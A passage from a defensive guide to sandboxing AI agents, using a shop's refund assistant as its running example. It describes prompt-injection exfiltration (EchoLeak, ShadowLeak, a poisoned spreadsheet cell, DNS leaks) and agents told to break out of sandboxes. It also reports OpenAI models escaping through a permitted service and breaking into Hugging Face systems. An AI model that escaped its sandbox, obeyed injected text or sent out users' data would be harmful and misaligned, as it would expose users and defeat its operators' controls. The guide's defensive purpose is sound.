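The test may start other programs, such as a file converter. These inherit the same limits, so a script can't escape them by launching another script. If one of these programs tries to write outside the project, the kernel returns an error. If Codex stops unexpectedly, bubblewrap kills the command. When the command ends, Codex adds the command's output to the conversation. That output is still untrusted, because a sentence in a spreadsheet cell can pass through the sandbox into the model's input unchanged.

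A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's guide to isolation, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands, but the agent's own file-editing tools and any add-ons run directly on the host. Anthropic also offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that encloses the whole agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) instead keeps the agent outside the sandbox and runs every command it issues in a separate Linux environment containing only the folders the agent's owner has chosen. Willison released three prototypes, one of which uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation that web browsers also support.

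According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the command without protection. An administrator can set it to refuse instead. The separate runtime refuses to start if its settings file is invalid. If the default file does not exist, the runtime starts with no network access and almost nowhere to write, so starting without an error does not prove that it loaded the operator's settings. For a public service such as the shop's, refusing to run the command is the only sensible choice because nobody is there to see a warning.

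### Which files the code may read, change and delete

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the working folder but read almost the entire computer. Broad read access is convenient for developers, whose tools use libraries from all over the disk, but it exposes their private keys. They can protect the keys by denying access to the home folder and then allowing the project folder again. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Network limits stop code from sending out any keys it reads, and file limits stop it from changing the system to restore its network access.

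When code runs in a container or virtual machine, the operator chooses which host folders to mount, or make available inside it. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, offers three modes for each folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only suits files that the agent only needs to consult. The no-delete mode prevents the agent from deleting files while it tidies a folder, but an agent that can still edit a file could presumably overwrite everything in it, and a backup protects better against that.

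Symbolic links can defeat rules about folders. A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another location. Suppose the shop allows its code to read anything under `/work`, and an uploaded archive contains a link named `/work/mugs.csv` that points to a password file elsewhere. Software that checks only the name approves the request because the name is under `/work`, and the operating system then follows the link and opens the password file. Anthropic therefore advises resolving links before checking the path. On a Mac, this can block legitimate access. The folder `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so the user has to grant access to `/private/tmp`.

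A program can correctly approve a path and still open the wrong file, because another process may replace the file with a link after the check but before the program opens it. Sandlock avoids this race by leaving path rules to Landlock, so the kernel applies them as part of opening the file.

Some files are dangerous to change because other software will later run them. For example, a project's version history can contain hooks, which are small programs that start automatically when a developer saves a new version. A hook planted by sandboxed code would later run outside the sandbox with all the developer's rights. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex keeps the version history and its own settings folders read-only, even inside a writable project. Anthropic's runtime blocks changes to hooks, to the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and to files that define the agent's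 commands and add-ons.

On a Mac, the runtime checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it does not cover projects that the agent creates or downloads afterwards. Anthropic tells users that, after an unattended run, they should inspect the folders they left writable.

Settings files can also harm a user who opens a project that a stranger prepared. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a folder before the user had said whether they trusted it. In the most direct case, the project's settings named a command to run at start-up, so opening the project ran it. Anthropic responded by making Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. Codex may similarly start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. The shop has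 no equivalent trust prompt for its customers, so its spreadsheet tool should never take settings from an upload.

Whatever code leaves behind can also affect the next session. The simplest protection is to discard the file system after each session, as Anthropic does with claude.ai. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code, intellectual property and passwords do not build up in it. If a user wants to keep some of the results, Sandlock can hold all changes in a separate layer. The user can inspect the changes after the command finishes, then apply or discard them.

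### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it had chosen a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. This design protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' sessions apart, but it gives Claude no permanent workspace and no access to the user's computer or files.

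Claude Code could not work that way because a coding agent needs the developer's files and tools. It runs on the developer's machine in a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic accepted this weaker boundary because developers can usually tell whether a command is dangerous by reading it. Developers also install software from untrusted sources several times a week, so the agent adds to a risk they already manage.

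Cowork's users also choose a folder on their own computer, but most of them cannot tell whether a shell command will delete their files. Anthropic decided that asking them to approve commands would be pointless and that the boundary had to be absolute. It put the agent in a full virtual machine, and later moved the agent's control loop outside, leaving only the code inside. Only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder are visible inside it. Some restrictions operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would hold even if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine.

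Anthropic's main rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge the agent's next actions. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the user is watching. A developer who leaves Claude Code running unattended overnight can judge its actions no better than a Cowork user could, and Anthropic's own guide recommends isolating the whole agent if it runs without permission prompts.

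Anthropic reports that the standard parts (hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor) were dependable across all three products, while software it had written itself failed, including the code that read project settings too early and a custom network proxy. It says this is because attackers have tested the standard parts for far longer. This is one company's experience, and Red Hat's kernel flaw shows that a serious bug can go unnoticed in a standard part for nine years. Still, thousands of organisations benefit when someone finds and fixes a bug in Linux or gVisor, whereas a small company that writes its own path checker would have to find the bugs alone.

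### Ready-made sandboxes

Operators rarely need to assemble these parts themselves. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. Like Claude Code, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and it adds its own sandbox for Windows. Its cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. On a developer's machine, Codex turns network access off by default, and OpenAI recommends write access only for folders under version control, where the developer can undo an unwanted edit. The Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, because the container can block system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container and switching the inner sandbox off, but a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

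Separate sandboxing products can enclose any agent. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares four of them: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Nono and OpenShell restrict processes on the host's kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox give each agent a microVM. Docker Sandboxes also includes a private copy of Docker, which solves a common compatibility problem for coding agents.

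The products also differ in what their owners can change later. According to Vaughan's *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox but lets administrators update network rules while an agent is working. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Microsandbox does not, by default, switch on any of the extra protections that Linux can add around a sandbox, such as system-call filters, though an operator could add them.

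In *AI Insight #5*, published in September, staff at the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting told agents running on Claude models to break out of four sandboxes. The agents tried to read a password file in the project, read files outside the project, write or delete files outside it, reach the internet, send data out, and run dangerous commands. No sandbox blocked all six.

Claude Code's sandbox protected well against unauthorised writes, but the agent read the password file and sent all of it to an outside server. This may have been possible because TNG had switched off permission prompts, and Claude Code normally asks before contacting a new domain. On Linux, Nono could not block an individual file inside an allowed folder, and its network limits needed careful configuration. The other two sandboxes were TNG's own. One blocked access to the password file and to everything outside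 the project, but it relied on prompts to build its rules. The other was a Docker container in which an agent deleted the whole file system without harming the host.

TNG designed the test and built two of the four entrants, so its ranking deserves some caution. The specific failures are more useful than the ranking. Three of the six attacks involve reading files or sending data, and their outcomes depended heavily on configuration. The deletion inside the container is arguably a success for the sandbox, since the container's file system is meant to be disposable.

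### A sandbox for the shop's spreadsheets

The shop should first decide whether it needs to run model-written code. It keeps the code runner because customers send spreadsheets in many different layouts. If they all used the same template, the model could call a fixed program to add up the columns. Even that program would need some isolation, because a damaged or malicious file can trigger bugs in the software that opens it.

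With a process sandbox or an ordinary container, a single kernel bug could let a stranger's file compromise the shop's server, with no developer watching. That leaves gVisor and microVMs. The closest precedent is Anthropic's use of gVisor for claude.ai, which, like the shop's service, runs code for many users on the operator's machines. gVisor is also fast enough. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

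The microVM is better if the shop's servers support it. It exposed less of the host in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's first two measurements, and it runs a real Linux kernel, so spreadsheet libraries should work normally. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated machines for running agents' code, with separate environments for users who must not share data. If hardware virtualisation is unavailable, as on some rented servers, gVisor is a good substitute.

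The start-up delay is negligible. If a fifth of the shop's 100,000 yearly conversations included a spreadsheet, and each microVM took 0.3 seconds to start, the delays would total 100 minutes a year. The shop might use the following settings, with invented figures for the limits.

| Part | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A new microVM for each conversation, deleted at the end | No customer's code can reach another customer's file |
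| Uploaded spreadsheet | A copy under a fixed name, read-only | The code cannot alter what the customer submitted, and the model cannot choose the path |
| Results folder | Writable, up to 50 MB | The program can save its working without filling the disk |
| Everything else inside | Python and a spreadsheet library, read-only | The code finds no shop data, settings or passwords |
| Network | None | Adding up a column needs no connection |
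| Time and memory | 30 seconds and 512 MB | A faulty or hostile program cannot occupy the server |
| If the sandbox fails to start | Refuse the file and pass the claim to staff | The code never runs unprotected |

The agent's control loop runs outside the microVM, as in Willison's design, so the microVM needs neither the shop's system prompt nor the model's API key. The application copies the spreadsheet in, runs the program and copies out the result. It accepts only regular files of a limited size from the results folder and ignores symbolic links, since a link harmless inside the microVM could point to a real file on the server.

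The shop could rent such sandboxes from a service like E2B instead of running Firecracker itself. Then it wouldn't have to install updates, but it would have to trust the provider to do so. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell which version of Firecracker E2B's cloud service was using, so the shop should ask before signing up.

With these settings, an attacker who takes over the microVM through a poisoned spreadsheet finds only the spreadsheet he uploaded. He can still make the program return a false total, such as 40 broken mugs when the customer ordered four. The refund tool therefore has to treat the total as the customer's unverified claim and check it against the shop's own order records.

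## Controlling network traffic and credentials

The microVM that totals spreadsheets needs no network connection, but the rest of the shop's application needs one to reach the model, the order database and the payment provider. Unless something limits where the traffic goes and what it can contain, an attacker could use the connection that carries refund requests to steal a customer's address.

Limits on egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox for other systems, work only if the sandbox also limits file access. Claude Code, for example, lets a user turn off the sandbox's file limits but keep its list of permitted domains. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can then edit files that later commands read or run, including Claude Code's own settings, and so widen its access the next time. Locking the list of domains reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the lock applies only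 to commands inside the sandbox, and a script planted by a sandboxed command may later run outside it.

A coding agent has to read source code, so only a network rule can stop it from sending that code out. One careless exception can undo limits on both file access and network traffic. Anthropic gives the example of Docker's control socket, a special file through which programs send Docker commands. A sandboxed program that can reach this socket effectively controls the host.

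### One way out

The standard design gives the sandbox a single route out, through a proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that makes requests on behalf of the code inside. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container that has no outside network and is linked to the proxy only by a socket. The proxy allows only requests to destinations on an allowlist, and it can log all the traffic. A microVM can use a virtual socket in the same way. On rented cloud machines, the operator puts the agent in a private network with no internet connection and sets the firewall so that the agent can connect only to the proxy.

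The sandbox must block every network route except the proxy, because programs can ignore the proxy. Most command-line tools look up the proxy's address in a standard setting, but Anthropic notes that the built-in function for fetching web pages in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores this setting by default. A program that uses this function will connect directly if a direct route exists, and so will an attacker's program.

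*Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security rules, closes this gap with a firewall rule. The rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. Before each run, automatic checks try several ways around the restrictions and confirm that permitted operations still work. Docker's sandboxes similarly block all outside connections except web traffic through the proxy.

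An allowlist should contain domain names, such as `api.github.com`, because the numerical addresses behind them change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, therefore calls for firewall software that can filter by name. The healthcare deployment in *Caging the Agents* used rules based on numerical addresses, which needed regular updates. It also gave each type of agent its own allowlist. Development agents could reach GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents could reach Slack and Telegram. With one shared list, an attacker who hijacked a development agent could have posted the company's code to a Telegram chat.

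Looking up a domain name can leak data. Before connecting, a program queries the Domain Name System (DNS) for the numerical address, and the query reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server. If hostile code looks up a name in that domain that contains a stolen password, the attacker receives the password even when the firewall blocks every later connection.

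BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes this gap in an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Amazon had advertised the mode as complete isolation, but the security firm's researchers used DNS lookups to control a session from outside. Amazon closed the gap after they published in March. In late April, however, a practitioner who writes at haitmg.pl found that the same service's private-network mode still leaked unless the customer had added a separate DNS firewall. In Anthropic's design, lookups fail inside the container, and the proxy resolves only the names it is about to contact. An operator who rents a sandbox should try a lookup from inside it before relying on a claim of isolation.

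Commercial agents differ in how much internet access they allow by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* states that Codex's cloud version has no internet access during a task unless the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Shell* explains that in its hosted containers, an administrator sets an allowlist for the whole organisation, and each request can choose only from that list. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist. Cursor gives its cloud agent internet access by default, so customers who want limits have to configure them. The agent also runs every command without asking, and Cursor acknowledges in its documentation that an injected instruction could make the agent upload code to a malicious site.

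Even a well-placed proxy may see only part of each request. Programs encrypt most web traffic, so an ordinary proxy can read only the site name that the program gives when it connects. In domain fronting, the program gives the proxy a permitted name but asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. This works when one hosting company serves both sites and does not compare the two names. Operators who need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but they must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept it. Such a proxy also handles every password and message in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

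### Requests that leave from somewhere else

Some outgoing requests never pass through the sandbox's proxy. For example, when a reply contains an image, the customer's browser fetches it automatically and sends any data in the image's address to whoever runs the image's server.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses public reports to reconstruct a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's email and documents. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. The instructions lead Copilot to put confidential text into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software fetches the image without a click.

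The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The browser rule failed because the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the data reached the attacker through that service.

The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

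The browser rule is called a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser to specify where a page may load images and scripts from. Reddy and Gujral advise permitting only the sites the application needs, without wildcards, and checking links against a list before displaying them. They ran no experiments, so their ratings of which defence would have stopped which step are informed judgements. But the role of the Microsoft service supports a firm rule that a site that fetches addresses chosen by others should not be on the list, even if the operator owns it.

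Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram create another route because they can fetch a link as soon as it appears in a message, to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that the preview sends the same kind of request as a click would. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) shares a remedy from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is for an application that posts to Slack to turn off previews for its own messages. The shop would need that setting if its assistant sent refund questions to staff in a Slack channel.

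Agents that browse the web need a more flexible rule, because nobody can list every useful site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead lets its agents fetch a page automatically if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded the page's exact address. An address with a customer's order number added to it would fail this check, and the agent would look for another source or show the user a warning.

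This check greatly narrows the channel but doesn't close it, because an attacker could publish several pages in advance and learn a little by seeing which one the agent opened. The shop avoids this problem because its assistant links only to the shop's own pages.

Requests can also start on the model maker's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. An attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find private data and visit a web address containing that data. OpenAI's servers made the request, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests. A web search that the model maker runs would also bypass the shop's proxy, so the shop should turn off such hosted tools. On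 developers' own machines, the sandbox's list of domains does not limit Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An attacker who steals a password or API key can use it from anywhere, long after the conversation that leaked it has ended, so it is safest to keep these credentials out of the sandbox entirely. *Caging the Agents* reports that a healthcare team audited its machines and found 12 API keys in start-up scripts, where any code an agent ran under the same account could have read them. The team moved the keys to a broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests.

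OpenAI's hosted containers use a broker to protect keys. The operator registers a key for one domain. The model and its code are given only a placeholder, such as `$API_KEY`, which they use in requests. When a request goes to the approved domain, the broker, a separate program, replaces the placeholder with the real key. If an injected instruction makes the agent send its key anywhere else, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

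*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, adds the condition that its gateway inserts the key only after authorising the particular call. The design also puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, but *aiAuthZ* describes the broker as the stronger protection because an agent that got around the gateway would still have no key to use.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of a broker that ties each credential to one host. Code in the sandbox first called the approved service. This call had to succeed, because a sandbox with no working network would also leak nothing. The code then contacted other services, including some that echo whatever they receive, to test whether the credential was sent with the request. All five checks of the host rule passed, as did two checks that the code could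 not see the credential. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on one platform, but seven checks are too few to show much about how it would fare against a determined attacker.

If an approved host includes the request's headers in its response, the real key comes back into the sandbox. Operators should therefore check what a service returns before attaching a key to requests sent to it.

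A broker can also inspect what a request would do. Anthropic does this when Claude Code, running in the cloud, saves work to GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent submits changes, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the changes are going to the permitted branch (one line of work within a project) before attaching the real GitHub token. If an injected instruction leads the agent to try to overwrite a different branch, the proxy blocks the attempt, even though the user's token would have permitted it.

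When code inside the sandbox has to hold a credential, that credential should have narrow permissions, expire soon, and be easy to revoke. In Anthropic's Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token for one session. The token has fewer rights than the user, and revoking it does not affect the user's own login. OpenAI advises giving the software inside a sandbox a key that can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. It also warns operators not to copy a powerful key from a secure vault into the sandbox at start-up, because the agent's code can read the copy.

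Another option is to limit when secrets are available. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. This works for a password to a private software library, but not for credentials the agent needs to call a service during the task.

Brokers prevent credential theft, but a hijacked agent can still make any request that the broker approves. The shop's model has no access to the payment provider's key, yet it can repeatedly request refunds, and the broker will attach the key to each request it approves. The refund tool therefore still needs its €200 limit.

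### Two leaks at Anthropic

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out a tricked employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the leak, and adds that a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

The 96% failure rate applies only to the single prompt used in all 25 runs, and a model more likely to flag credential transfers might have refused. But an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until the model complies. A file rule that hid the credentials, or an egress rule that blocked the outside address, would have prevented the transfer regardless of the wording.

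After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that several of the company's internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

An egress rule does not help if the attacker can collect the data at a permitted address. An outside party reported such a leak in Cowork, whose proxy had to permit `api.anthropic.com` because the product cannot work without Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Claude contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. Although the virtual machine worked as designed, the proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

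Anthropic fixed the flaw by checking whose account a request uses. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses, which would have opened a route like the one in EchoLeak. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program with a valid key. But because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, hostile code with full control of that machine could presumably tamper with it.

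The company now regards each entry on its allowlist as a grant of capability, because permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. For Cowork, permission to contact the model had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic customer's account.

Long ready-made lists of allowed domains can leave a route for stolen data. Codex's preset list for software development contains about 70 domains, and *Permission Denied* used a list of 205. Codex's list includes `github.com`, from which an agent can download a library. But anyone can open a GitHub account, and an agent with a key to an attacker's account could publish stolen data there. Docker and Anthropic both warn about broad domains like this. Before adding a domain, an operator should find out who else can hold an account on the site and whether the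 agent could write to it.

Operators can then narrow the entry to the functions the task needs. Codex, for example, can restrict requests to the HTTP methods that normally only retrieve information. An agent can then download a package from a software library but cannot upload a file by the ordinary methods. The address of a download request could still contain stolen data, but the attacker would need access to the library's logs to read it. The restriction would achieve almost nothing on a site the attacker controls, because the attacker could read the logs there. It is therefore useful alongside a short list of allowed domains but is a poor replacement for one.

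### When the permitted service gives way

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal security tests reached the internet through the one service their sandboxes were allowed to access, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's most important change is that it has built network controls intended to ensure that one compromised workload or supporting service cannot, by itself, open access to the internet or other internal networks. In practice, an operator has to treat every service that a sandbox can contact as part of the sandbox's boundary. A service that needs outside access should have its own allowlist, enforced by a separate system that the service cannot reconfigure.

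A second barrier helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01%. But if the same administrator's password controls both, a thief who obtains it can open both, so the second barrier adds little protection.

OpenAI is also moving model-written code, and software that this code could compromise, into more isolated sandboxes. It is investing in automated attacks that use its own models to test the isolation continuously. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

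The models in the July tests ran without many of the safeguards that surround OpenAI's public products. In a later test, the company found that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These measures don't directly restrict what the models can do, however, and over many runs even the lower rate can produce some attempts, which the network controls have to stop.

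An assistant that answers questions about a shop's mugs is a far smaller threat than a model instructed to find security flaws, but the shop can still easily adopt the same principle. For example, the machine that holds the shop's help-page index does not need to contact the internet, so the firewall can block it from doing so.

### An allowlist for the shop

The shop writes a separate list for each part of the application, so that a flaw in one part does not give access to another part's connections. The customer's browser also needs an entry, which the shop enforces by setting a content security policy and checking links before it displays a reply.

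| Who connects | Destination | What the entry permits | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet microVM | None | Nothing | All traffic, including name lookups |
| The agent's control loop | The model maker's service | Requests for replies, using the shop's key | File storage, hosted web search, any other customer's key |
| Order lookup tool | The order database | One fixed query for the logged-in customer's orders | Other queries and all changes |
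| Refund tool | The payment provider | Refunds to the original card, within the €200 limit | New payments, transfers to bank accounts, free-text notes |
| Help-page search | The shop's search index | Reading published pages | Editing pages, searching the wider web |
| Confirmation program | The email provider | One fixed message to the address on the account | Other recipients, wording or attachments |
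| Customer's browser | The shop's own website | Images from one folder, links to shop pages | Outside images and links, addresses that redirect elsewhere |

The model maker's entry needs the most care. A rule that checked only the domain would leave the shop open to the leak that Cowork suffered, so the shop's proxy removes any key already in the request and adds the shop's own. This keeps an attacker's key from leaving the shop's network. The proxy also accepts only the path for generating replies and rejects requests that switch on tools hosted by the model maker. It can read these requests without special certificates because the control loop sends them to the proxy, which then encrypts them before sending them out. Every conversation still reaches the model maker, because the assistant cannot work otherwise, and the shop has to cover that in its contract.

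The refund entry bans notes because they could leak private data. If the payment provider prints a merchant's note on the customer's bank statement, a hijacked assistant could send a fraudster a small refund with private data in the note. The refund tool can instead accept only a fixed list of reasons, such as "damaged" or "not delivered".

The browser entry depends on how the shop's website behaves. Many shops' websites have a feature that fetches and resizes a picture from any address. An image link that uses this feature could send data out through the shop's own domain, much as the Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. Allowing images only from a folder of stored pictures excludes that feature. The shop should also remove any page that forwards visitors to an address given in the link.

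Suppose a spreadsheet contains malicious instructions for the assistant to send a customer's order history to an outside server. The code in the microVM has no network connection, the browser blocks images from the attacker's site, and the application removes any outside link before the customer sees it. But none of these rules stops a false refund claim under €200, because its destination, account and amount are all allowed.

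## Keeping untrusted text away from tools that can do harm

To catch misuse of a permitted tool, the application has to control what text the model has read when it chooses the tool and where the values it fills in come from.

### One poisoned cell in a single-model design

Suppose the shop had kept its email tool so the assistant could send customers summaries of their claims. A café owner downloads a claims template from a website, lists her broken mugs in it and uploads it. She asks the assistant to total the mugs and email her a summary with the order details. The template's author has hidden an instruction in one cell for the assistant to send the customer's order history to an outside address.

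In a single-model design, the application runs the spreadsheet code in its microVM and adds the output, including the hidden sentence, to the conversation. The model then looks up the café owner's 12 orders, which she is entitled to see. It now has her request, her data and the attacker's instruction in one stream of text, and it can call the email tool. If it follows the instruction, it fills in the attacker's address and the application sends the email.

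None of the earlier barriers fails in this attack. The microVM contains the code, the lookup tool returns only her own records, and the email provider is on the allowlist. Whether the data leaves depends entirely on how well the model resists injection.

### Willison's two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

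For the café owner's request, the privileged model outputs a request for the upload, and the controller stores the contents under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then outputs a request for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the stored text, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to email `$VAR2` to the customer. It receives only the variable names, so the hidden sentence never reaches it. The sentence may have taken over the quarantined model, but that model cannot send email.

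The controller may pass an answer back to the privileged model if software can check it against a fixed list, such as "damaged", "late" or "missing". Any other text from the quarantined model could carry the attack. Willison proposed the pattern without measurements and called it "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The pattern also relies on the user's input being trustworthy, so it does not help a customer who has been tricked into pasting an attacker's instruction into the chat.

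In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues identified a further gap. Suppose the café owner wants the summary sent to her insurer, whose address is in the spreadsheet. The quarantined model has to find the address, and the hidden sentence can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan and calls the correct tool, but the email goes to the attacker.

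### CaMeL and the origin of data

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python before any model reads untrusted data. For the insurer request, the program might look like this:

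```
sheet   = read_upload()
total   = ask_reader("How many mugs broke?", sheet, whole_number)
insurer = ask_reader("Find the insurer's address", sheet, email_address)
orders  = get_my_orders()
send_email(to=insurer, body=[total, orders])
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must answer in the stated format. An interpreter runs the program line by line, calls the tools and stores the results. It also tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted data counts as untrusted too.

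| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `sheet` | The upload | The customer and the shop |
| `total` | The upload, through the quarantined model | The customer and the shop |
| `insurer` | The upload, through the quarantined model | The customer and the shop |
| `orders` | The shop's database | The customer and the shop |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the inputs and their tags and allows or denies the call. The shop's email policy might accept only the address on the customer's account or one she has confirmed. Since `insurer` came from the upload, the interpreter would stop at the last line and show her the address so she could notice a substitution. If she asks for the summary to be sent to herself, the program uses the address from her account, and the interpreter doesn't need to ask her about it. In both cases,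 the hidden sentence cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the cell.

A cruder rule, like SEAgent's, would block the email whenever the assistant had read an upload, even if the café owner wanted to send only her own summary. *Data Flow Control* (2026) makes the same criticism of defences that restrict access to tools or data without tracking how the data moves.

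CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as trusted information alone determining the plan for which tools run and in what order. Untrusted data can influence which existing branch of the plan the program takes, but it cannot add a branch.

The protection for data is weaker because it depends on the policies. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information between requests, notes that each tool's policy has to be correct and complete. Simpler systems give each value one label for sensitivity and another for trustworthiness, then apply the same rule everywhere. Fides, one of the defences surveyed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), uses such labels. A uniform rule leaves less room for mistakes, but it cannot express every exception an operator might want.

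Knowing where a value came from also does not show that it is true. In the smart-lock attack on CaMeL described earlier, an attacker replaced a daughter's ID in a message with his own. A policy that rejected IDs found in messages would have stopped him, but it would also have rejected the daughter's real ID, which had the same origin. Someone would have had to confirm the ID by other means. Likewise, the shop still has to check `total` against its order records.

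Willison worries that ordinary people cannot maintain security policies. This matters less for the shop, whose own programmers would write them. A bigger problem for the shop is that CaMeL treats the user as trusted. It protects the café owner from the template's author, but the shop still needs refund limits to protect it from a café owner who falsely reports broken mugs.

### Checking each piece of code before it runs

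CaMeL's planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, which is difficult when the next step depends on what a document contains. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model read the data and write its program in stages. Before each piece of code runs, a compiler checks that every name exists, every input has the right type and the result is of the kind requested. If any line fails, none of that piece runs, so a type error in a later line can't leave a refund half-finished. The model then tries again with the error messages.

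LACUNA has an optional check that limits what the code can access. Permission to use a tool is a value in the program, and code can call the tool only where the programmer has made that value available. The shop could leave the email permission out of the step that reads spreadsheets. If the hidden sentence led the model to write an email command there, the compiler would reject it. The model could still misuse the permission in a step that has it, because the compiler doesn't check whether an email should be sent.

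Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on the AgentDojo tasks and compared it with CaMeL's published results. The percentages are the shares of tasks completed.

| Model and design | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 949 |
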